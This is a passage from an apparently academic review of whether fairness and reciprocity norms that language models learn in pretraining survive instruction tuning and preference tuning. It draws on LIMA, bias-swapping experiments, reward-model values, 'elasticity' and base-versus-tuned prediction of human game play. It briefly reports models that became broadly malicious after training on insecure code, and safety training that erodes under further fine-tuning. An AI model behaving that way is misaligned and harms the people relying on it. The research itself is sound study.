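But explanations of this kind are easy to find once the result is known. A commenter raised this objection in a discussion of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, about models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Supporters explain that the model inferred a malicious character. The commenter replied that they could also have explained a model that stayed benign, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers. One defender answered that the code looked deliberately bad, and cited a model that was trained to use outdated bird names and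 began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. The commenter conceded that this case was harder to explain away.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* gave the general idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. Zhou and colleagues tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without any preference tuning. They took 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the other 250 themselves. Crowd workers judged the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 percent. Thirteen examples of how to handle harmful requests were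 enough for the model to respond safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

The hypothesis concerns what a model knows and can do. A base model surely knows how to describe a fair split, but this doesn't settle what an assistant offers when it plays an economic game. If 1,000 examples can select a helpful style, a different 1,000 might select selfish behavior, so the small number of examples counts as much against the survival of norms as for it.

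Later work has made the hypothesis more precise and somewhat weaker. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared Llama 3 8B tuned on the LIMA examples with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific examples worked far better, so the model needed to learn more than a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information a model needs to reach a given score by searching for the shortest program, including any data or new weights, that gets it there. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes gave strong performance. But getting the best performance from a base model could take megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude, so it does a great deal even if it adds little knowledge.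 "Split the money equally" and "keep everything" are both very short programs by this measure, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which one a model will follow by default.

A model can also keep what it learned from text but use it differently after post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined models at several training stages as they judged whether an AI had written a text. The models' representation of the text survived post-training, but their judgments got worse. Post-training had altered weights in the early layers and changed how the models used that representation to answer the question. Similarly, an assistant could still represent a $2 offer as unfair but accept it.

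### Swapping the instruction data

Research on cognitive biases gives better evidence about models' tendencies, as opposed to their knowledge, and at first it counted against this view. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested base models and their tuned versions for three human biases. One was the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Tuning seemed to have created this bias. The score, which measures how much more often a model chooses an option once it becomes certain, was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for an instruction-tuned successor and 0.67 for one that had also been through RLHF. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after tuning.

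Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't show whether tuning created a bias or brought out something already prepared in pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two possibilities by swapping instruction datasets between OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The models' developers had originally tuned OLMo-7B on Tulu-2 and T5-11B on Flan.

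1. They tuned each base model on its own instruction data three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights that tuning adds. This showed how much bias scores vary by chance.
2. They tuned each base model on the other's instruction data, again with three seeds. With two base models, two datasets and three seeds, they had 12 tuned models.
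3. They scored every model on 32 biases, treated the 32 scores as a point in space, and checked whether the points grouped better by base model or by instruction data.

Some biases nearly vanished with one random seed and were strong with another, but averages over three seeds were more stable. In the grouping test, the base model mattered more than the instruction data. The silhouette score in the table runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for tighter, better separated groups.

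| How the models are grouped | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Grouping models by base model did about as well as using an algorithm that formed its own groups, but the score of 0.104 was still low. Models with different base models were only about 12 percent farther apart than models that shared one. For instruction data, the difference was 4 percent. Pretraining influenced the overall pattern more than instruction data did, but both influences were fairly weak.

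OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the training text may not explain the whole difference. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much more alike in design. Other developers had already tuned both on Tulu-2 and on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The tuned models again grouped mainly by base model.

In this experiment, the biases that stayed with each base model were mostly not visible before tuning. OLMo's certainty score was 0.00 as a base model and −0.13 after its original tuning, while T5's went from 0.09 to 0.17. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores on the biases where the two had differed, and most T5 models still had positive ones. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning then brings out. If fairness works this way, pretraining could be the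 main cause of an assistant's offers even if they changed a lot during tuning, which makes the view harder to refute.

### Tendencies that tuning does set

Pretraining seems to contribute little to some tendencies. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a remark that the answer is C. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B switched to the suggested answer about 5,950 times, and the base version 11 times. In four of five model families, the base model switched less than 4 percent as often as the tuned one. The researchers found only a weak trace of a latent bias in the base models' activations.

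The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base version switched more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the cause, but they couldn't test it. If they are right, a base model can learn an assistant's habits during pretraining, and a recent base model that offers half might have learned to do so partly from earlier assistants' output.

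Tuning data can also set a model's opinions quickly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tuned the same base models on two different datasets and tracked their stances on topics such as immigration. When they tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of taking a neutral stance rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. The same model tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, hardly became more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 15 points. Standard preference tuning then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built preference pairs that differed in values, tuning on them did shift the model's stances.

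These findings are compatible with the swapping experiment if tuning determines how a model behaves on the topics its examples cover and pretraining influences the rest. WildChat and Alpaca contain answers on political topics, and a model can copy their stance. Instruction examples probably seldom teach a model to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with a higher expected value, so the base model's influence remains visible in those choices.

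Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found a similar division within a single model's training. They gave models 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", each 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model's most common answer persisted in the everyday situations, and shallow if it did not. Olmo 3 7B had a deep bias on 9.8 percent of requests as a base model, 10.8 percent after instruction tuning and 12.6 percent after all its post-training. Over the same stages, shallow biases rose from 8.0 to 25.0 and then 38.9 percent. The biases added by post-training were therefore mostly tied to a particular wording.

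Among the instruction-tuned model's deepest biases, the favorite answer matched the base model's in 62 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for the shallowest. So even though the share of deep biases was stable, they weren't all the same biases. Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove. Further tuning for variety reduced them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But if deep biases started at the 10.8 percent given above and shallow ones at 25.0 percent, tuning removed about two fifths of each kind.

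Researchers could use the same method to study the equal split, by checking whether a model that offers $5 out of $10 also divides rent, credit and leftover food evenly. By analogy with the butterflies, an equal split that appears only when the prompt resembles an economics experiment would more likely come from post-training.

### Reward models that start with preferences

The reward models used in preference tuning inherit some of their values from the language models they are built on, even though this stage should be the most able to override pretraining. To measure this, Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and with communion, such as "love"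 and "family".

Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The difference is one of degree, since even the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring words included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). For Gemma-based models, the averages were five and zero.

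Christian and colleagues traced the difference between the reward models back to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and then to the base versions. Both versions showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the same words. Checking the base versions was essential because Meta and Google instruction-tune their models differently, and that alone could have produced the difference. The researchers also compared instruction-tuned models of many sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model, Llama favored "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma, and the gap tended to grow with size.

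They then trained their own reward models on top of the two small instruction-tuned models, using the same preference data and settings for both. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed open. Across runs of different sizes, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after the same number. Another group's reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may also preserve its preferences.

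So preference data can override an inherited value, but it may take a lot of data. The study is also more relevant to fairness than the others in this section because it includes a dictionary of moral words. Llama-based reward models ranked fairness words higher than Gemma-based ones did on prompts for something good, but there was no clear difference on prompts for something bad. A reward model that gives the word "justice" a high score won't necessarily do the same for an answer that gives away $5.

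### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general reason to expect the effects of pretraining to last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that models are elastic, meaning that after tuning, further training on almost anything tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining.

The argument begins with data compression. If a model gives a token probability p, an efficient code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. A model that predicts text better can therefore store it in less space, so training it to predict is equivalent to training it to compress. A model of limited size can't capture every pattern in its data, so it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset best.

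Now suppose that a model compresses a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller third one. As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the other two less well. Ji and colleagues derive that the loss on each is inversely proportional to its size:

pretraining size × pretraining change ≈ alignment size × alignment change

If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times the size of the alignment dataset, the model moves about 10,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more.

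The proof treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets at once, each counting in proportion to its size. But developers train on datasets in sequence, and the latest data have far more influence than their share of the total. Otherwise LIMA's 1,000 examples would have had almost no effect. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as their main theoretical limitation. These assumptions make the experiments more persuasive than the proof.

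One set of experiments tested resistance, the idea that a model moves back toward its starting point more easily than away from it. The researchers tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the narrowest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The result could also mean that the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

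Another set of experiments tested rebound, the idea that a more heavily tuned model returns to its pretrained behavior faster when it is tuned again. Ji and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples began safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then leveled off, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behavior again. Experiments with positive and negative film reviews gave the same result. Rebound was stronger in larger models (up to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of a small model that had trained on more text (up to 3 trillion tokens).

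The fall in safety might show only that the models learned what the new examples taught, because the second round of training taught the opposite behavior. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) addressed this by also training models on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, and the models still became less safe. Models that the researchers had trained to misbehave also stopped quickly after a little training on benign answers. Unlike Ji and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that models reverted quickly however long the first round of tuning had lasted.

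They also found that behavior learned from narrow data is less stable. In the simplest form of their theory, the pull on a model's rate of good answers is

−A × C + (1 − A) × D

Here A is the probability of a good answer, and C and D measure how concentrated the good and bad answers, respectively, are on a few wordings. C and D are sums of squared probabilities, so C is 1 if every good answer is the same and 0.2 if there are five equally likely ones. With A = 0.9 and D = 0.2, the pull is −0.88 when C is 1 and −0.16 when C is 0.2. In the experiments, models that had learned safety from a fixed template lost it faster than those that had learned it from varied answers. If a developer taught a model to answer "$5" in the same words every time, that habit might be easy to remove.

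Another of their results doesn't fit elasticity well. The researchers trained models toward a behavior, trained them back until they scored about the same as before, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned the behavior. Tuning had left a trace that no longer showed in the output, so a model that behaves like its base version again still differs from it. Other researchers have adopted and refined elasticity. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies it to single training examples, and concludes that the examples most likely to push a tuned model back toward its base version are those that differ most from what the tuned model would have answered.

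### From biases and words to splits and punishment

These studies measure biases in judgment, one-word answers, opinions, safety and the tone of film reviews, mostly in small open models. None measures how a model divides money or whether it gives up money to punish others. Applying the results to fairness requires assuming that sharing and punishing are more like the certainty effect, which tuning data probably seldom address, than like opinions about immigration, which tuning data can quickly change.

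A norm learned from text might survive post-training in one role and not in another. Survival is plausible for punishment, because few instruction examples are likely to involve paying to reduce a stranger's earnings, and raters may be indifferent to it. It is less plausible for offers, because raters will probably prefer a generous answer to a greedy one, and developers want assistants to be considerate. Training for agreeableness could also unintentionally lower the smallest offer a model accepts as a responder.

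Even if the assumption holds, the swapping experiment can't detect a norm that all base models share, because it relies on differences between them. A fairness norm learned from human writing should be present in nearly all base models. Suppose OLMo and T5 had both learned to offer half and kept doing so after tuning. All 12 tuned models would offer half, and their offers would not group by base model. The result would be the same if neither base model had the norm and both instruction datasets taught it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure the base models' offers too, or tune on data that favor unequal splits.

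Elasticity implies only that a model tends to return to its base version's behavior, whether or not that behavior is fair. If a base model offers $5 half the time and less otherwise, as in the earlier example of preference tuning, an assistant that always offers $5 would become less generous on average as it returned to that behavior. Its offers would be closer to the human distribution, but fewer would be fair.

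The argument from quantity also depends on post-training staying small. Anthropic is confident that persona selection explains an important part of current assistants' behavior, but less confident that this will remain true as post-training becomes longer and more intensive. A commenter on LessWrong raised the same concern, citing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which reinforcement learning eventually uses more computation than pretraining and gradually distorts the assistant's character. The experiments on instruction data and elasticity used relatively short supervised tuning, so they provide little evidence about models trained with that much reinforcement learning.

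## The view that post-training replaces learned norms with approved behavior

An assistant may also be fair because post-training made it so. Raters reward answers they approve of, and people do many things they wouldn't recommend. If someone asks a model what to do about a business partner who cheated them, a rater will probably prefer an answer that suggests a calm conversation to one that suggests cheating back, although plenty of people would cheat back. After enough of this training, the model may predict that people will forgive when they would actually retaliate, and may forgive when it plays games itself.

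On this view, post-training keeps only the cooperative side of reciprocity. People return favors and admire others who do, so raters have no reason to discourage this behavior in a model. People also withdraw cooperation, hold grudges and bluff, but few would endorse this in an assistant's answer. If this view is right, a tuned model should predict human behavior less accurately than its base version does, mainly in games long enough for grudges to form.

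Results from post-trained models are mixed. Most models in Bin Tareaf's public goods games kept up their contributions, which fits the view, but those that Liu and colleagues tested punished unfair splits more often than people did. A defender of the view could reply that people admire someone who stands up for a stranger more than someone who takes revenge, but that explanation is easy to come up with after seeing the results. Comparing base models with their tuned versions is a better test.

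### Games with and without a history

In 2026, researchers made this comparison for 120 pairs of open-weight models, each consisting of a base model and a tuned version from the same developer. The largest had 72 billion parameters. The models had to predict more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, which usually loses value with each round of delay.
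- In persuasion, a seller repeatedly recommends products and a buyer decides whether to trust the recommendation.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller with different valuations haggle over a price.
- In the repeated matrix games, two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of the battle of the sexes, in which both want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model a text of the game that stopped just before the person's choice. They took the model's probabilities for the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then correlated these probabilities with people's actual choices and counted the model with the higher correlation in each pair as the winner.

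Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons. The researchers also split three of the games into the first round and all later rounds. They filtered out unreliable pairs separately for each split, so the totals differ.

| Game | All rounds, base–tuned | First round, base–tuned | Later rounds, base–tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
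| Repeated matrix games | 81–13 | – | – |

Tuned models won more often in the first round and base models won far more often afterwards, as the replacement view predicts. But of the tuned models' early leads, only the one in bargaining is clearly more than chance. Chance would often produce leads as small as theirs in persuasion and negotiation, or their 20 to 12 lead in the first three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Base models won the middle rounds of that game 93 to 23 and the last three 92 to 27.

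Two other results fit this view. In persuasion, base models won 29 to 2 when the seller knew the product's quality and so could bluff, but only 32 to 14 when the seller didn't know it. The advantage of base models also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

Even the best base models predicted bargaining only moderately well, with correlations of about 0.45. Some tuned models did worse than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 as a base model and −0.27 after tuning, so the tuned version tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused than when they accepted.

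The human players in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games played against language models, which the experimenters introduced only by a name. People may retaliate differently against an opponent that writes like an assistant, so the data may not represent ordinary human bargaining well. But base and tuned models had to predict the same decisions, so this doesn't obviously favor either.

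### Games played once

The researchers then tested 71 pairs on 2,416 games that people had played only once, with about 93,000 human decisions. Each game had two players and two moves. Here tuned models won 57 to 14 overall and in all 12 types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between lotteries, which involve no other player.

This reversal rules out the simple explanation of the first result, that tuning just damaged the models, because then they should have done worse everywhere. The researchers conclude that tuning makes models "normative", meaning that they predict people's behavior well when it follows theory or good manners and badly when it doesn't.

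The detailed results for the one-shot games are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Every model's reported correlation with human choices in these games falls between −0.13 and 0.16, whether the model is base or tuned. If those figures are right, neither kind of model could predict the games, and the 57-to-14 count compares predictions that were all very poor. But the figures may be wrong, since the researchers also report that both human choices and the models' predictions correlate clearly with game theory's solution. Until someone resolves this, the one-shot result is weaker evidence than the result for repeated games.

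### Prompt formats and filters

The result of a comparison like this depends on the format of the prompt. If the prompt ends in a way that makes "accept" an unlikely next word, the base model's probabilities mean little. If the prompt doesn't look like a chat, the tuned model may be at a disadvantage.

The researchers tried 14 formats. Their standard one ended in a partly completed data record with an empty field for the decision, which led base models to give about 90 percent of their probability to the valid choices. When they replaced the record with a looser ending, such as "Answer:" or "I", that share fell below 10 percent. Four formats, including one that removed the players' messages and kept only the numbers, left too few usable pairs.

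Base models kept their advantage over tuned models across the usable prompt formats. Some formats changed the task, for example by explicitly asking the model to predict what a participant had decided, since a tuned model might otherwise have given its own answer. Others described the player as selfish, concerned with fairness or guided by gut feelings. If tuned models did worse only because they avoided selfish or emotional answers unless prompted to give them, these descriptions should have removed the gap.

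The nearly ten-to-one ratio depends partly on which pairs the researchers counted. They excluded a pair from a game if either model gave less than 80 percent of its probability to valid choices, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. With no exclusions, base models won 380 of 480 comparisons, or slightly less than four to one. For persuasion, some intermediate thresholds gave results as close as 39 to 28, which could be due to chance. The 120 pairs are also not fully independent, because 32 of them are Qwen models and some pairs share a tuned model. The base models' overall advantage looks reliable, but its exact size is uncertain.

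### Across the rest of psychology

Binz, Akata and colleagues asked the same question about human behavior in general in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains one person's session, from the instructions to the last response. The researchers measured the probability a model gave to each response the person made, using the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining.

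Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The researchers report the differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values.

| Kind of post-training | Average loss of fit to human responses (d) |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 |
| Reasoning training | 0.14 |
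| Training to process images | 0.07 |

The effect is remarkably consistent, but its d of 0.11 is below even 0.2, which by convention counts as small. If the penalties followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prediction by the base model would be better than a randomly chosen one by the tuned model about 53 percent of the time.

The gap also seems to be growing. For Qwen's instruction-tuned models, it averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved with each generation, so the gap widened because post-training took away more. This weakens the argument that post-training is too small to change much, although the trend comes from a single developer.

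These averages cover far more than fairness. Only seven of the roughly 110 studies new to Psych-201 are economic games. The gap appeared in every domain but was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, which studies how people process language. In one psycholinguistics task, people press one key for English words like "seaplane" and another for non-words like "bunkpunk". Raters presumably don't care which key a person presses, so a preference for approved behavior can't explain why post-training makes models worse at predicting these key presses. Binz and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that post-training optimizes for something other than imitating people. If that is enough to explain the loss in word recognition, it may also be enough to explain much of the loss in bargaining.

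The two studies also have conflicting results on risky choices. Tuned models were better at predicting choices between lotteries in the comparison of 120 pairs, whereas Binz and colleagues found that tuning worsened predictions in every domain. The difference may come from the measures, since overconfidence greatly increases a logarithmic penalty but has little effect on a correlation. It may also come from the transcripts in Psych-201, which show what a person has already done in the session. A base model, trained only to continue texts, may be good at picking up an individual's habits from such a record.

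A rival explanation for the result in repeated games is that base models may predict people better from the second round on because they are better at continuing any pattern, even if they know no more than tuned models about how people retaliate. The researchers who compared the 120 pairs list the use of history as one of several possible causes they have not separated. A test could help separate them by comparing predictions for people who retaliate with predictions for people who follow an arbitrary but regular pattern. If the base models' advantage were equally large for both, it would have little to do with reciprocity.

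The studies are also not fully independent, because Psych-201 includes data on repeated games and one-shot games from the same two sources that the other comparison used.

### Preference collapse

Preference tuning might remove retaliation by making rare behavior even rarer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this effect, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. The 120-pair comparison presents its result as the first evidence of preference collapse in predictions of human behavior.

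Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer a forgiving answer and 40 percent a retaliatory one. A standard reward model turns this into a difference in score equal to the logarithm of the odds, here log(60/40). Putting that difference into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

tuned odds = starting odds × (rater odds)^(1/t)

As before, t is the weight on staying close to the starting model. The table shows how often the tuned model forgives.

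| Forgiveness in the starting model | After tuning, t = 1 | After tuning, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

With t = 1, the tuned model matches the raters' 60 percent only if the starting model was evenly divided. Xiao and colleagues emphasize this bias toward the starting model, which remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, an answer that had almost no probability in the starting model still has almost none after tuning, whatever the raters think. This preserves what the model had learned before preference tuning, so it supports the view that norms survive at least as much as the view that they are replaced. With t = 0.1, a modest majority of raters comes close to deciding the outcome, as the replacement view requires.

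To look for lopsided starting probabilities in Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompts. The starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were less lopsided. Length may be one cause, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which usually makes a long answer far less probable than a short one. This length effect wouldn't apply to a choice between "accept" and "reject", so the finding is weak evidence of how lopsided a model's starting probabilities are in a bargaining game.

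Collapse also can't by itself explain the negative correlations with human decisions in bargaining. Suppose a base model gives acceptance a probability of 0.8 for a good offer and 0.4 for a poor one. If tuning multiplies both odds of acceptance by 7.4, the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.83. The gap narrows, but the good offer's probability is still higher. To produce a negative correlation, tuning must have changed which offers get the higher probabilities.

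Binz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. After post-training, the models' most probable answers matched a smaller share of human choices. If post-training had only made the models more certain, those answers would not have changed, so lost variety isn't the whole explanation.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a reward for varied answers, so that the ideal solution matches the raters' proportions exactly. The simplest version made OPT-1.3B produce mostly nonsense because it also rewarded variety among meaningless strings. A revised version applies the reward only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. By the researchers' measure, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29 percent for Llama 2 7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. But a model trained this way would match what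 people approve of rather than what they do. If 90 percent of people retaliate and only 40 percent endorse retaliation, the training would push the model toward retaliating 40 percent of the time.

### The stage at which values change

Instruction tuning may cause most of the change in a model's norms before any rater compares two answers, although the replacement view usually attributes that change mainly to raters. Bhatia and colleagues asked models 550 questions on 11 political and social topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

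On other topics too, models quickly took on the stances in their instruction data. In WildChat, 72 percent of the relevant conversations were neutral, and in a sample of those, 62 percent were refusals to take a position. In Alpaca, 67 percent of cases were supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so the stances were a side effect. A model could likewise learn to forgive from example answers that happen to be conciliatory.

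Standard preference tuning then changed much less, but some shifts were still sizable. On climate action, PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 20 points, while SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised it by 27 points and DPO itself by one point.

The choice of training method mattered more when the researchers created 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite stances. They trained a small Llama 3 model to prefer one side, and in a separate run the other. On abortion, DPO increased supportive answers by 84 points and opposing answers by 90 points in the respective runs. PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either direction. The researchers attribute this to PPO's penalty for diverging from the starting model, and they found larger shifts when they reduced the penalty. Raters can therefore replace a model's stance, but only with clearly contrasting data and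 a method that allows large changes to the model.

Similar evidence comes from much larger models. Google DeepMind took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only instruction tuning, and compared them with the released models. The instruction-tuned versions behaved very similarly to the released ones in tests of moral dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating on programming tasks. The team had not expected this, and warns that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

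If this pattern extends to reciprocity, which nobody has shown, what models learn about cheating and revenge from the instruction examples matters more than the raters' reactions. The 11 topics include fair labor rights but not bargaining or retaliation, and Gemini's safety tests don't measure how it treats someone who has betrayed it. The comparison of 120 pairs contrasts base models with finished ones, so it can't separate the effects of the stages in between.

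### Approved behavior and rational behavior

The word "normative" can refer to what people approve of or to what a theory of rational choice recommends. The two often conflict in games. Game theory's standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, which few people would call good behavior.

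In the one-shot games, tuned models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than base models' predictions. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models, and the tuned model was closer in 59 of 76 pairs. Human choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so moving toward it should improve predictions. But this suggests that tuning taught the models to predict textbook strategy rather than kindness. Games of this kind are common in textbooks, and the researchers suggest that tuning may reinforce the textbook answers.

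For repeated games, the researchers instead argue that annotators reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers. A correlation with human decisions can't show whether this is right, because it doesn't reveal the direction of a model's errors. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a model that predicts too much forgiveness and one that predicts defection in every round would both miss how people respond to each other. The first error would support the replacement view, while the second would look more like the standard answer taught in economics.

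Bargaining also fails to distinguish agreeableness from financial self-interest. Responders who want to be agreeable accept a poor offer, and so do those who care only about money and see that waiting would lose them more of it. Only people who resent the offer refuse it. A tuned model that overpredicts acceptance could therefore have learned either pattern, and GPT-4o's willingness to accept $1 is ambiguous for the same reason.

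Both large studies also measure how well models predict people. Worse predictions don't imply fairer play, because a model that had become greedier would predict people badly too. To find out whether tuning removes retaliation, researchers have to let base and tuned models play and compare what they do after the other player defects.

### Lost knowledge or changed expression

The study that compared the 120 pairs argues that a model's knowledge about people survives tuning, and that tuning changes which patterns of behavior the model expresses. This concedes a good deal to the view that norms learned from text survive post-training. Both sides can agree that a tuned model still has some representation of grudges and bluffs. They disagree mainly about how much this matters if the model no longer acts on it by default.

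The evidence for preserved knowledge is too weak to support the argument. Tuned models' good predictions in one-shot games show that tuning did not damage them generally, but not that their knowledge of retaliation survived, since players in one-shot games have nothing to retaliate for. If that knowledge is intact, a suitable prompt should bring it out, but base models kept their advantage over tuned models when prompts described a selfish or emotional player.

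Binz and colleagues tested the related idea that telling a model about a particular participant helps it predict that person's behavior. They placed an interview before each transcript, covering details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis. The effect ranged from a d of −0.02 to 0.02, which is practically zero. It was no larger in studies of development, where age is known to matter. Base models didn't benefit either, so post-training doesn't explain the failure. Knowing someone's age is very different from knowing that they hold grudges, so the test is more informative about simulating individuals than about hidden norms.

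Further training can bring models closer to human behavior. Binz and colleagues also evaluated Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on the experiments in Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On new tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's behavior better, with an average d of 0.28. This gain is at least twice the average loss from instruction or reasoning training. Post-training moves models toward whatever its examples and rewards favor, which in Centaur's case was recorded human behavior, so it doesn't inherently make models less human.

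## The view that models follow the prompt and hold no stable norm

The two views discussed so far both assume that a model has a settled way of sharing, which post-training either preserves or replaces. A third view is that a model has learned how different kinds of people share, and the prompt determines which kind it imitates. If a larger sum, a different opponent, a new wording or an assigned character can turn a generous offer into a greedy one, the generous offer may not have come from a norm. Researchers could then correctly find that fairness survived fine-tuning with one prompt and vanished with another.

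A norm can have conditions, so some changes in a model's behavior support this view more than others. Someone who always splits evenly with friends but bargains hard with companies has a norm, even though their offers vary. The strongest evidence for the view would be offers that change with something irrelevant to fairness, such as how a currency's name is written in the prompt. The weakest is selfish behavior from a model that was instructed to be selfish. Offers that change with the size of the sum or the identity of the opponent are harder to classify, because people disagree about whether those factors should matter.

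### Stakes and opponents

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others it advised a person. The other player was either a person or another AI. They also asked the models for the smallest share a responder should accept.

| Model | Mean offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
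| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

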